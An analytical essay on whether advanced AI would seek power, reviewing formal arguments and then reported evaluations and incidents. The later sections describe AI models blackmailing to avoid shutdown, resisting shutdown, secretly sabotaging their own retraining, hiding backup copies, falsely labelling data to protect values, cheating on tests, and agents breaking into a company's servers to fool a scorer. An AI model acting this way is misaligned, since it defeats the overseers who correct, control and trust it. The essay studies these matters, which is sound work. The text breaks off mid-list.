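In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to supply that support. They started from the fact that many goals can produce the same behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent's behaviour was consistent with either the goal of getting the coin or the goal of reaching the end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

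Krakovna and Kramar call all the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training the "training-compatible goal set". Suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can accept or avoid shutdown, and from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. The training rewards don't limit how much the agent values these new states. Swapping the values of two of them gives another goal that fits the training, so the voting argument applies again. If avoiding shutdown gives the agent *n* suitable states that it can keep returning to, then at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, the minimum share is again 3/4.

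The proof also assumes that training is equally likely to pick any of the compatible goals. This is the most important assumption, and CoinRun is a reason to doubt it. The agent there learned the wrong goal, but it was clearly related to the right one. A random choice would usually produce something much stranger, such as valuing one arbitrary spot on an unfamiliar level. Training methods favour some ways of extending past behaviour over others. Researchers need experiments, including the shutdown tests they run on current models, to find out whether the favoured ways lead to seeking power.

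Another assumption favours staying on more directly. Krakovna and Kramar require all rewards to be zero or higher. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the rewards for some other states repeatedly, so staying on can only add to its total. An agent that lost a point for every minute it ran would have a good reason to accept shutdown, but the proof does not cover such an agent. Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them.

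### What the theorems leave unproved

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems support the claim that agents would avoid shutdown, but an agent that wants to stay on does not necessarily want to take control. Avoiding shutdown would matter a great deal if an agent were already trying to take control, because people could not simply turn it off. Turner and colleagues meant their conjecture about resources to bridge the gap between avoiding shutdown and seeking control. They also count an agent as seeking power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which it could do in order to save whales.

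Thorstad also proposes reversing the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. In the robot example, Off might become 27 Dreamland states, while staying on still leads to three states. If all 30 rewards come from the same distribution, Dreamland is best with probability 27/30, or 90%. The counting argument then implies that most agents would choose Dreamland, so the danger seems easy to fix.

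Nobody expects this to work, because an intelligent agent would presumably see that the dreams are all much the same and value them about equally. But then we can infer little about an agent's preferences from the number of states on each side, and the original argument against shutdown relied on that number.

A defender could answer that the outside world contains more differences that matter. Every dream is the same to an agent that cares about paperclips, factories or patients, but the possible futures of the world are not. This is reasonable, and developers do want agents that care about results in the world. But it replaces total ignorance about the agent's goals with an assumption about them. If such assumptions are allowed, a critic may add that developers also train agents to accept correction.

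Thorstad's last objection is that counting swaps doesn't show which values an agent is likely to have. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who finds robbery mildly good, and if we add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of shuffling the numbers favour some crime. That doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one, because Thorstad's values came from upbringing and moral learning, not chance. Thorstad expects that a superintelligence with a decent, though imperfect, ability to learn values wouldn't get its values by chance either. The objection works against anyone who treats the share of swaps that favour seeking power as the probability of it, but it is less reassuring to someone who doubts that training instils values as reliably as a human upbringing does.

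### Gallow's random desires

Gallow is more generous to the thesis, and grants that Sia has desires and that, without careful design, they are like a random sample from all possible desires. The question is then what a perfectly rational Sia would probably do. (A later version of the paper has the less friendly title *Instrumental Divergence*.)

In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are as likely to favour one act as the other, however the choice is set up. This is consistent with the robot example, where staying on has an advantage because it lets the robot choose the best of three options later. Off beats each of A, B and C half the time, but it beats all three at once only a quarter of the time.

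Gallow accepts that advantage and finds three biases. Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that give it more choices later. The first bias arises because the value of an uncertain act is an average over many outcomes, good and bad, so the act seldom looks like the best option. An act with a certain result is more likely to look either excellent or terrible.

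Gallow doubts that any of these biases amounts to a drive for power. A plan to eliminate humanity might leave a lot to chance, since its outcome depends on how people fight back. A future without people might also contain fewer choices, because other agents keep forcing new decisions on us. In another example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if it survives. A bias towards having more choices later makes Sia likely to pull the trigger. But this result depends on the safe option ending the game. If the safe option led to a long series of further decisions, as surviving usually does, the same bias would favour safety.

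These biases are also modest. Gallow shows that Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing each act when there are three, and at least a 12.5% chance when there are four. An act can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion prefer round ones, so they choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

A commenter on Gallow's draft argued that it overlooks the central case. In the commenter's example, Sia has a million steps in which to make small changes to the world. In a step before these, it can either start making changes at once or improve its technology so that each later change is ten times as large. For any two complete plans, each may be equally likely to be better than the other, yet nearly all the best plans could start with better technology. Gallow replied that there is a bias towards the improvement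 because more plans begin with it, and a bias against it because its results are harder to predict. Gallow didn't know which bias would be stronger.

The commenter then changed the example so that all consequences are predictable and the improvement changes only the size of the available actions, not their number. Neither bias applies in that case, and the advantage of better technology seems real. It comes from the assumption that technology increases an agent's effect on nearly everything it might care about. That seems true of our world, but it doesn't follow from rationality alone, which is what Gallow set out to investigate.

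### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

Of the items on Bostrom's list, Gallow's analysis most strongly supports keeping one's goals. Suppose Sia will later choose between A and B, and can now change its desires so that it will certainly choose B. If it keeps its desires, it will choose whichever it likes better. There are three possible outcomes: Sia gets A with its old desires, B with its old desires, or B with new ones. If Sia's liking for each is an independent draw from the same distribution, it likes the third best one time in three, so it keeps its desires two times in three. But changing its goals can sometimes be the best way to achieve them. For example, Sia's only goal might be to press a button, where each press makes it want instead to press a second button that changes its desires back.

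Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish rationality about means, or taking suitable steps towards one's goals, from rationality about ends, or choosing goals for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on rationality about means. A student who wants to be a doctor might lose interest and stop studying. If she studied for as long as she had the goal, she never neglected the means to a goal she had. They argue that an AI that abandons its goal likewise does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

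In the LessWrong discussion *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic calls this a debate over words and says the AI systems to fear are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him enjoy killing, because he can foresee the deaths and objects to them now. In another reply, a commenter writes that an agent with such preferences judges every future state by its *present* values, not by the values it will have then. The commenter thinks people will probably build AI systems like this, since people are roughly like this themselves.

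The critics are right about agents that care about results in the world. Such an agent judges any proposed change to its goal by the goal it still has. Southan and colleagues' argument fits the student better, because she didn't choose to lose interest. It is a useful reminder that goals can drift without anyone, including the agent, making a mistake about means. An agent with no reason to protect its goals might let people correct it, which would remove one of the main obstacles to safety, but it would also have no reason to protect good goals.

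### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, examines what it means to promote a goal, which these arguments usually take for granted. The claim that resources help with most goals requires an account of promotion. Bostrom's wording suggests a probabilistic account, on which something promotes a goal if it "would increase the chances" of achieving it. On other accounts in the philosophical literature, promotion depends on fit with the goal. Sharadin argues that neither kind supports the alarming version of instrumental convergence, and that accepting either one weakens it.

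If "promoting" a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, then whether power promotes an agent's goal depends on what the alternative is. For an agent trying to deliver milk, getting more computing power raises the chances of success compared with having no computer at all, but lowers them compared with leaving for the shop right away. Decision theory avoids this problem because an agent that compares all its options and picks the best doesn't need to work out whether any of them "promotes" its goal. However, the argument then applies only to agents that choose in that way.

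### Tarsney's defence of a weaker thesis

Tarsney answers Gallow and Thorstad by defining power in terms of *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney then considers a random agent, which always maximises its expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. We know nothing about what this agent values except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. There are several ways to define "a wider range" precisely, and they have different consequences.

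| Why the first position gives more power than the second | What a random agent does |
| --- | --- |
| It offers every lottery the second offers, and others besides | More likely than not to choose the first |
| It offers all of those, with room to improve on each in every direction | Almost certain to choose the first |
| It offers a relabelled copy of the second's lotteries, and others besides | At least as likely to choose the first as the second |
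| It offers such a copy, with room to improve in every direction | More likely than not to choose the first |

The second row gives the strongest result, and the proof is simple. In the stronger position, the agent can always improve on the best lottery available in the weaker position by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

Some of Bostrom's items follow, with a bit of idealisation. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it more power. Free information never takes a lottery away, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. (This is closely related to a theorem that I. J. Good published in the 1960s.)

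Gallow finds results of this type uninteresting. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, then it is useful. Free birthday candles are useful too, but nobody expects a superintelligence to hoard them. Tarsney answers that the results also help predict what an agent will give up for power. An agent that is certain to prefer a stronger position will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

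Tarsney concedes that real options are rarely so easy to rank, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. He also proves that no complete ranking by power can work for every agent. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes three outcomes and hates the fourth prefers the first position, which guarantees it a good result instead of giving it a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Without knowing what an agent wants, we can't tell which position it will treat as more powerful.

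This problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Every agent that maximises expected utility ranks that position at least as high as any other, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about a superintelligence that could realistically take over than about one of many AI systems in a crowded world, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things worth having. Several agents can also have complete power over the same thing, as when friends ordering a pizza would all go along with anyone's choice of toppings. Power becomes a contest when agents want different things and won't give way.

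An agent's incentive to seek near-absolute power depends on what it has to lose. Suppose it values total control at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and what it can expect from cooperating with people at *u*. An attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is higher than *u*. An agent that gets 95% of what it wants by cooperating would need a better than 95% chance of success. A paperclip maximizer that could get one factory by cooperating, or a whole planet by taking over, might try even with a very small chance of success.

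The calculation leaves out any dislike of taking power. Tarsney notes that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so the possibility of such a dislike should not reverse the general tendency to seek power. But developers will know something about their systems, and they can try to train them to dislike taking power. If a superintelligence were almost certain to succeed in taking power, being content with what it already had would do little to protect people. Their safety would depend mainly on whether it cared about them or objected to taking control.

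## What tests and incidents show about present AI systems

If most goals give an agent reasons to seek power, today's AI agents might already show signs of seeking it. Researchers look for such signs by giving models simulated jobs in which they could gain an advantage through blackmail, sabotage or ignoring an order to shut down. Since July 2026 they have also had a large real case to study, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

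### Blackmail

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

In tests by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, according to Fortune (2025). In a summary quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic wrote that the 16 models it tested misbehaved when this "was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals". In a more extreme version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

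Critics suspected that the models were playing a part, since a story with a secret affair and a deadline makes blackmail an obvious next step. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic later reached a similar view in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They concluded that Claude took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from human writing about how AI behaves in such stories. In a related sabotage test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

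A model that is role-playing a villain can still send real threats if it controls a real email account, so role-play can be dangerous. But role-play weakens the experiment as evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis, which is about agents that protect themselves because survival serves their goals. A model copying a science fiction character might make the same threat without that reasoning.

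Newer models behave much better on this test. Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on models from several companies, and got mostly refusals. It concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

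Some of the improvement came from training on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 this way, and found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may also have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising an evaluation.

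More encouragingly, Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This worked about as well as training on test-like scenarios, with only 1/28 as much training, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Good behaviour can therefore spread well beyond the examples in training.

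### Shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, for instance by disabling the script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

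Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to think shutdown was more than an interruption. When the user's message also told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

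Researchers at Google DeepMind then tried clearer instructions on three models. The models stopped resisting shutdown when the researchers explained that the way to allow it was to keep asking for the next problem. They also stopped when told that the shutdown would wipe them out and make way for a more capable system. A model that was trying to survive should have resisted more, so this result is evidence that the models had resisted out of confusion rather than self-preservation.

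Conflicting instructions don't fully explain why models resist shutdown, though. Developers put their standing instructions in a "system prompt", which models are supposed to give more weight than a user's message. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that moving the order to allow shutdown into the system prompt made most of the models Palisade tested more likely to resist.

Thorstad adds that the study used a single task in which nobody could be seriously harmed, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance to shutdown. The point about Grok 4 is true only of the runs in which the user had told the models to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, three of the leading models of the time resisted about nine times in ten, and a developer can't be sure to anticipate every instruction a model will need.

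### Sabotage and false labels

In 2026 Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in more realistic jobs. One AI model played the people and systems around the agent being tested, and another judged the transcripts. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model. Because they kept adjusting the scenarios until some model failed, they warn against using the results to rank models.

In one scenario, a fictional Google team planned to train away part of a model's ability to report on itself, and the agent had already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one of those 11, it swapped a file so that the training had no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, interfered secretly once. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although they often stopped or changed the work and told the team.

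In another simulation, Gemini behaved more like Omohundro's robot that resists being unplugged. It had instructions to accept shutdown gracefully, but it wrote "First, I need to back myself up" and published its memory files. When the operator asked it to remove them, it removed the visible copy and made a secret one. Lynch and colleagues report this as a single case, so we can't infer from it how often models behave this way.

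In their most informative experiment, researchers had models label 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The models had to say whether Claude had complied, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers then varied one sentence about what would happen to the labels.

| What the model read about the labels | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview |
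| --- | --- | --- |
| "Non-compliant" transcripts will teach future models not to refuse | 74% | 86% |
| "Compliant" transcripts will serve as the bad examples instead | 3% | 17% |

Since the transcripts and the right answers stayed the same, the stated consequence must have caused most of the false labels. The models seem to have lied to protect one of their values. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's rate of false labels from 86% to 7%, so some of the errors depended on loose wording. But when the researchers offered an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 still gave a false label 17% of the time. Models from other companies gave far fewer false labels, though the researchers had picked cases that Claude models were likely to care about.

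This resembles an agent's tendency to keep its final goals, which is on Bostrom's list. One Opus 4.8 transcript includes an objection to "manipulating my own development". The experiment shows that a model may deceive its developers to keep a value from being trained away. Anthropic had tried to instil the value in this case, so it wasn't a strange goal of the model's own, but a model with worse values might do the same.

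### Lessons from a chimp

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with 1970s research on whether apes could master human language. The paper, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, argues that the ape researchers read human traits into animals, relied too much on anecdotes and never stated a strong theory to test. It urges AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes.

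The criticism applies well to the Gemini backup story. A model trained on science fiction could produce such a transcript for reasons other than fear, though the striking words may lead readers to see a frightened mind. The criticism is weaker against the labelling experiment, because Lynch and colleagues changed one factor at a time and measured the effect.

Anecdotes are also useful in safety work because one transcript is enough to show that a failure is possible and that developers should look for it. The failures also occur outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues cite a case in which a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected an AI agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed.

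### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep them offline and apart from one another. On July 8 one agent found a way to leave messages for the others, and on July 10 another found login credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. The agents got into the company's servers the next day. Many stopped running on July 12, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

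Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or "collective".

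The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks they could not solve in the intended way. They had worked out how to get the answers by cheating, but assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject those answers. Most joined the attack to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. The assumption was wrong, and they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

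OpenAI had set the agents a goal, and they pursued it by means nobody had authorised, so the incident doesn't show AI systems with alien final goals. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common and earned rewards during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company thinks the agents' habit of messaging one another began with training for teamwork.

The incident gives more support to the claim that agents pursue resources as a means to other ends. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, and 66 showed an interest in gaining credentials or infrastructure for general use. OpenAI also describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and sought access that might be useful to the group.

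The agents showed less sign of a drive to survive. Several agreed to risky experiments that could end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One of them reasoned that it had probably lost its chance of passing anyway. An agent that values survival only as a means should accept such a risk when continuing would gain it little.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering. But these objections rarely changed what the agents did, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands. The agents seem to have meant these to fool the scorer rather than people, but they could also mislead a human investigator.

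OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It later estimated that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT can make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely. It also says that if the monitoring system it had by late August had been running at the time, staff would have been alerted more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both estimates come from the company responsible, which made them after its investigators had improved their monitoring to spot the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident.

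The independent investigation had limits too. The team spent six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They didn't have time to carefully check how the model had classified motives, and didn't study how training had produced the behaviour.

### Cheating and the limits of present agents

The agents' attempt to cheat was extreme, but such attempts are not unusual. UK AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes beyond the scope of a test or does something the rules forbid. The Decoder reports that every leading model UK AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat without being prompted to. Some recognised the rule in their reasoning and broke it anyway.

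The institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating and treats its results as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases. According to The Decoder, it also warns that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, because they could find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. Even if agents cheated in only 1% of runs, a company could expect about 100 cases of cheating in every 10,000 runs.

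Cheating on a task requires far less capability than taking over. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which agents both overstepped their authority and deceived someone. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR also judged that agents would need abilities well beyond those it had observed to keep unauthorized copies of themselves running while a company tried hard to shut them down.

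In five of the incidents METR collected, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR thinks routine monitoring could still catch all of them if someone runs it. OpenAI had this kind of monitoring but did not run it on the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### From present systems to superintelligent ones

Thorstad thinks few critics would dispute that some present systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones therefore probably will too unless developers prevent it. But Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe also requires future systems to resist shutdown *when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe*, and no experiment has tested anything like that. An agent might ignore a shutdown order to finish a maths problem but obey one that would prevent a disaster, because the disaster would ruin most of the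 things it cared about.

This reply assumes that the agent cares enough about things a human catastrophe would ruin, which a paperclip maximizer would not. The Hugging Face agents raise a different problem, because many of them voiced ethical objections and carried on anyway. They sometimes held back, though, and nobody knows whether they would have continued if lives had been at stake.

Good behaviour in tests does little to reassure people who fear catastrophe. A system that wanted power but was too weak to take it would have reason to behave well, especially if it suspected it was being tested. Critics can object that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because its supporters treat bad behaviour as evidence for it but dismiss good behaviour.

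The objection is a good one against anyone who dismisses every good result. But researchers can check whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, and whether it carries over to situations unlike those in training. If models kept passing these checks as they became more capable, that would be evidence against the fear. The evidence so far is mixed, and a superintelligence would not have the limits on ability that METR observed in present agents.

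## From misaligned goals to human disempowerment, and how likely it is

Tests can show that a system misbehaves, but the argument for catastrophe also depends on developers failing to give a superintelligence good goals, and on the system then taking power from people who want to keep it.

### Why good goals are hard to instil

Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that they can measure, but the measure may not capture what they want, a problem researchers call *reward misspecification*. Thorstad describes researchers training a system to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one by rewarding it according to how high the top of the red brick was when the system let go. The system learned to stand the red brick on its end and let it fall.

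Even a well-chosen reward can produce the wrong goal, a problem called *goal misgeneralisation*. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin is one example. Another system learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

People soon saw what was wrong with both systems because the games were simple and the mistakes were easy to see. A more capable system could be harder to catch, especially if it had a reason to hide its goals.

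Carlsmith thinks developers could succeed without getting a system's goals exactly right, as long as it never sought power in harmful ways in the situations it met. Developers could help by limiting what the system can do. He expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but gave only a 40% chance that a system meeting this practical standard would be much harder to build than a misaligned one that people would still want to use. Training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should expose many problems unless the system was deceiving its testers. Competition makes the task harder because careful developers fall behind if safer systems cost more or do less.

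### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares think failure is almost certain. AI Frontiers summarizes their book as arguing that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

Their case starts from the fact that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing the systems' goals. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2*, such systems break many assumptions that people usually make about their inventions. Nobody can yet look for a faulty goal in an AI system the way an engineer can look for the faulty beam in a failed bridge.

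Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives a system preferences only loosely related to what the training rewards, much as evolution left people with a taste for sucralose. They expect these preferences to be so alien that hardly any would require keeping people alive and free.

Developers also can't rely on trial and error in the usual way. They can learn from the failures of weak systems, but if a system able to overpower humanity fails, they might not get another chance. A method they have tried only on weak systems would therefore have to work the first time they use it on a strong one.

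All this is persuasive about how little anyone understands of what training produces, but it falls short of showing that failure is nearly certain. Evolution had no aims and never checked its results, whereas developers choose the training data, test the system and train it again. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate is now in human hands. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, but people control many aspects of how they build AI. (He adds that this control may not be good enough.)

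The point about trial and error depends on a large gap between the last system that can't take over and the first one that can. If capability rises slowly, developers can practice on systems that are nearly as strong. That practice might still mislead them, because a system has reason to rebel only if it expects to win.

A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The story makes a takeover easier to imagine but can't show that one is likely.

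In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say but finds that their book proves "a fair bit less than what it states". The reviewer also thinks that most people are calmer than Yudkowsky because they don't really believe anyone will build superintelligence, and that few of them have a worked-out reason to expect it to go well.

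### Understanding a value and holding it

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad presented this scenario to OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, telling it to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It listed sensible strategies. When Thorstad asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused, explaining that the goal was to end suffering and save lives.

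Thorstad credits the general point to the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models understand morality consistently well and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly worded instruction. Thorstad adds that wider training leaves less room for goals to misgeneralise. A simple game-playing agent may come to value keys for their own sake, but any current language model can explain why hoarding keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake.

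The standard reply is that understanding a value is different from holding it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent, or teaching it what people mean by "good", will not make it start trying to win. Likewise, GPT-4o's answer might show only that it knows what people want to hear. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task, and then carried on.

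This reply shows that understanding values is not enough to make a model act on them, but it doesn't show that language models lack the values they describe. GPT-4o explained what was wrong with the plan and refused it, and models like it refuse harmful requests every day. Developers trained it to act on what it understands, which is easier when a model already has that understanding.

Thorstad also asks how bad the misalignment would have to be to lead to human disempowerment. A system might care far too little about people losing control, which Thorstad calls "catastrophic underweighting". Or it might care about that but value something else so much that enough of it would outweigh the loss, which Thorstad calls "rapid swamping". Thorstad says no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to either. This describes the evidence fairly, but the known cases come from systems too weak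 to disempower anybody.

### Could people notice and stop it?

A system with bad goals would still need a way to overpower humans. Carlsmith's examples include paying, persuading or blackmailing people, meddling in politics, developing new technology and eventually using weapons. The system could also gain considerable power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services. But new technology can require laboratories, workers and experiments, all of which take time, and Carlsmith doesn't consider the system's success certain.

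Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an argument that people would pass many checkpoints at which they could stop such a system. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is the shortest: the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors point out that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, and so would have reason to preserve them until machines ran the whole economy. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt was warning of existential risk from AI himself, mainly through misuse.)

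Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, hack into military networks and hide copies of itself in many places. It could also embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that turning it off would do great damage.

Some of these replies assume a system that can do nearly anything. Even with money and stolen passwords, a superintelligence might need human workers for years to repair power stations and run chip factories. That makes early extinction less likely, but it offers less protection against disempowerment, since people could keep doing this work for a system they no longer controlled. Extinction and loss of control are different outcomes, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that extinction needs its own analysis.

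The Hugging Face attack partly answers Schmidt's question. People did notice, and Hugging Face locked the agents out about two days after they got in. But OpenAI took nine days to link the attack to its own agents, which were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer rather than hide from people.

According to Swoboda and colleagues, the more promising checkpoint comes before anyone builds a superintelligence. People would have to recognise that a system was about to become dangerous and agree not to build it. But new abilities can appear unexpectedly, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risk. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined.

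Governments may be more willing to step in. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, though only after their release. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a large panel, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

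Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure. Each could lead to product recalls, new laws or bans. People have held back from using technologies before. Nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power, and scientists don't clone humans. But these responses could fail if AI capabilities grew too fast, if safe systems couldn't compete with risky ones, or if misaligned systems behaved well until rebellion was worth the risk.

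Swoboda and colleagues also examine an argument from human frailty, which is that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings, such as careless design, too much trust in a product or weak regulation. On this view, there are good reasons to correct those failings anyway, so nobody needs to devote much money or effort to AI takeover scenarios. The Hugging Face attack fits this account quite well, because OpenAI had monitoring that could have raised the alarm but did not run it on that test.

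Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting human failings would reduce many serious risks, but they reject the conclusion. Researchers may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Teams could also each act sensibly and still create a danger when someone combines their work. A defender of the conclusion can call that a human failing too, but then so is every accident with any technology, and the advice becomes too general to be useful. Some failings may also be impossible to correct. Hinton and Yann LeCun, for example, are both pioneers of modern AI, yet they disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

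### Four ways to survive

Sceptics usually attack the story of how AI destroys humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask them instead to explain how humanity survives. They look ahead a few thousand years and find four main possibilities:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
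- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
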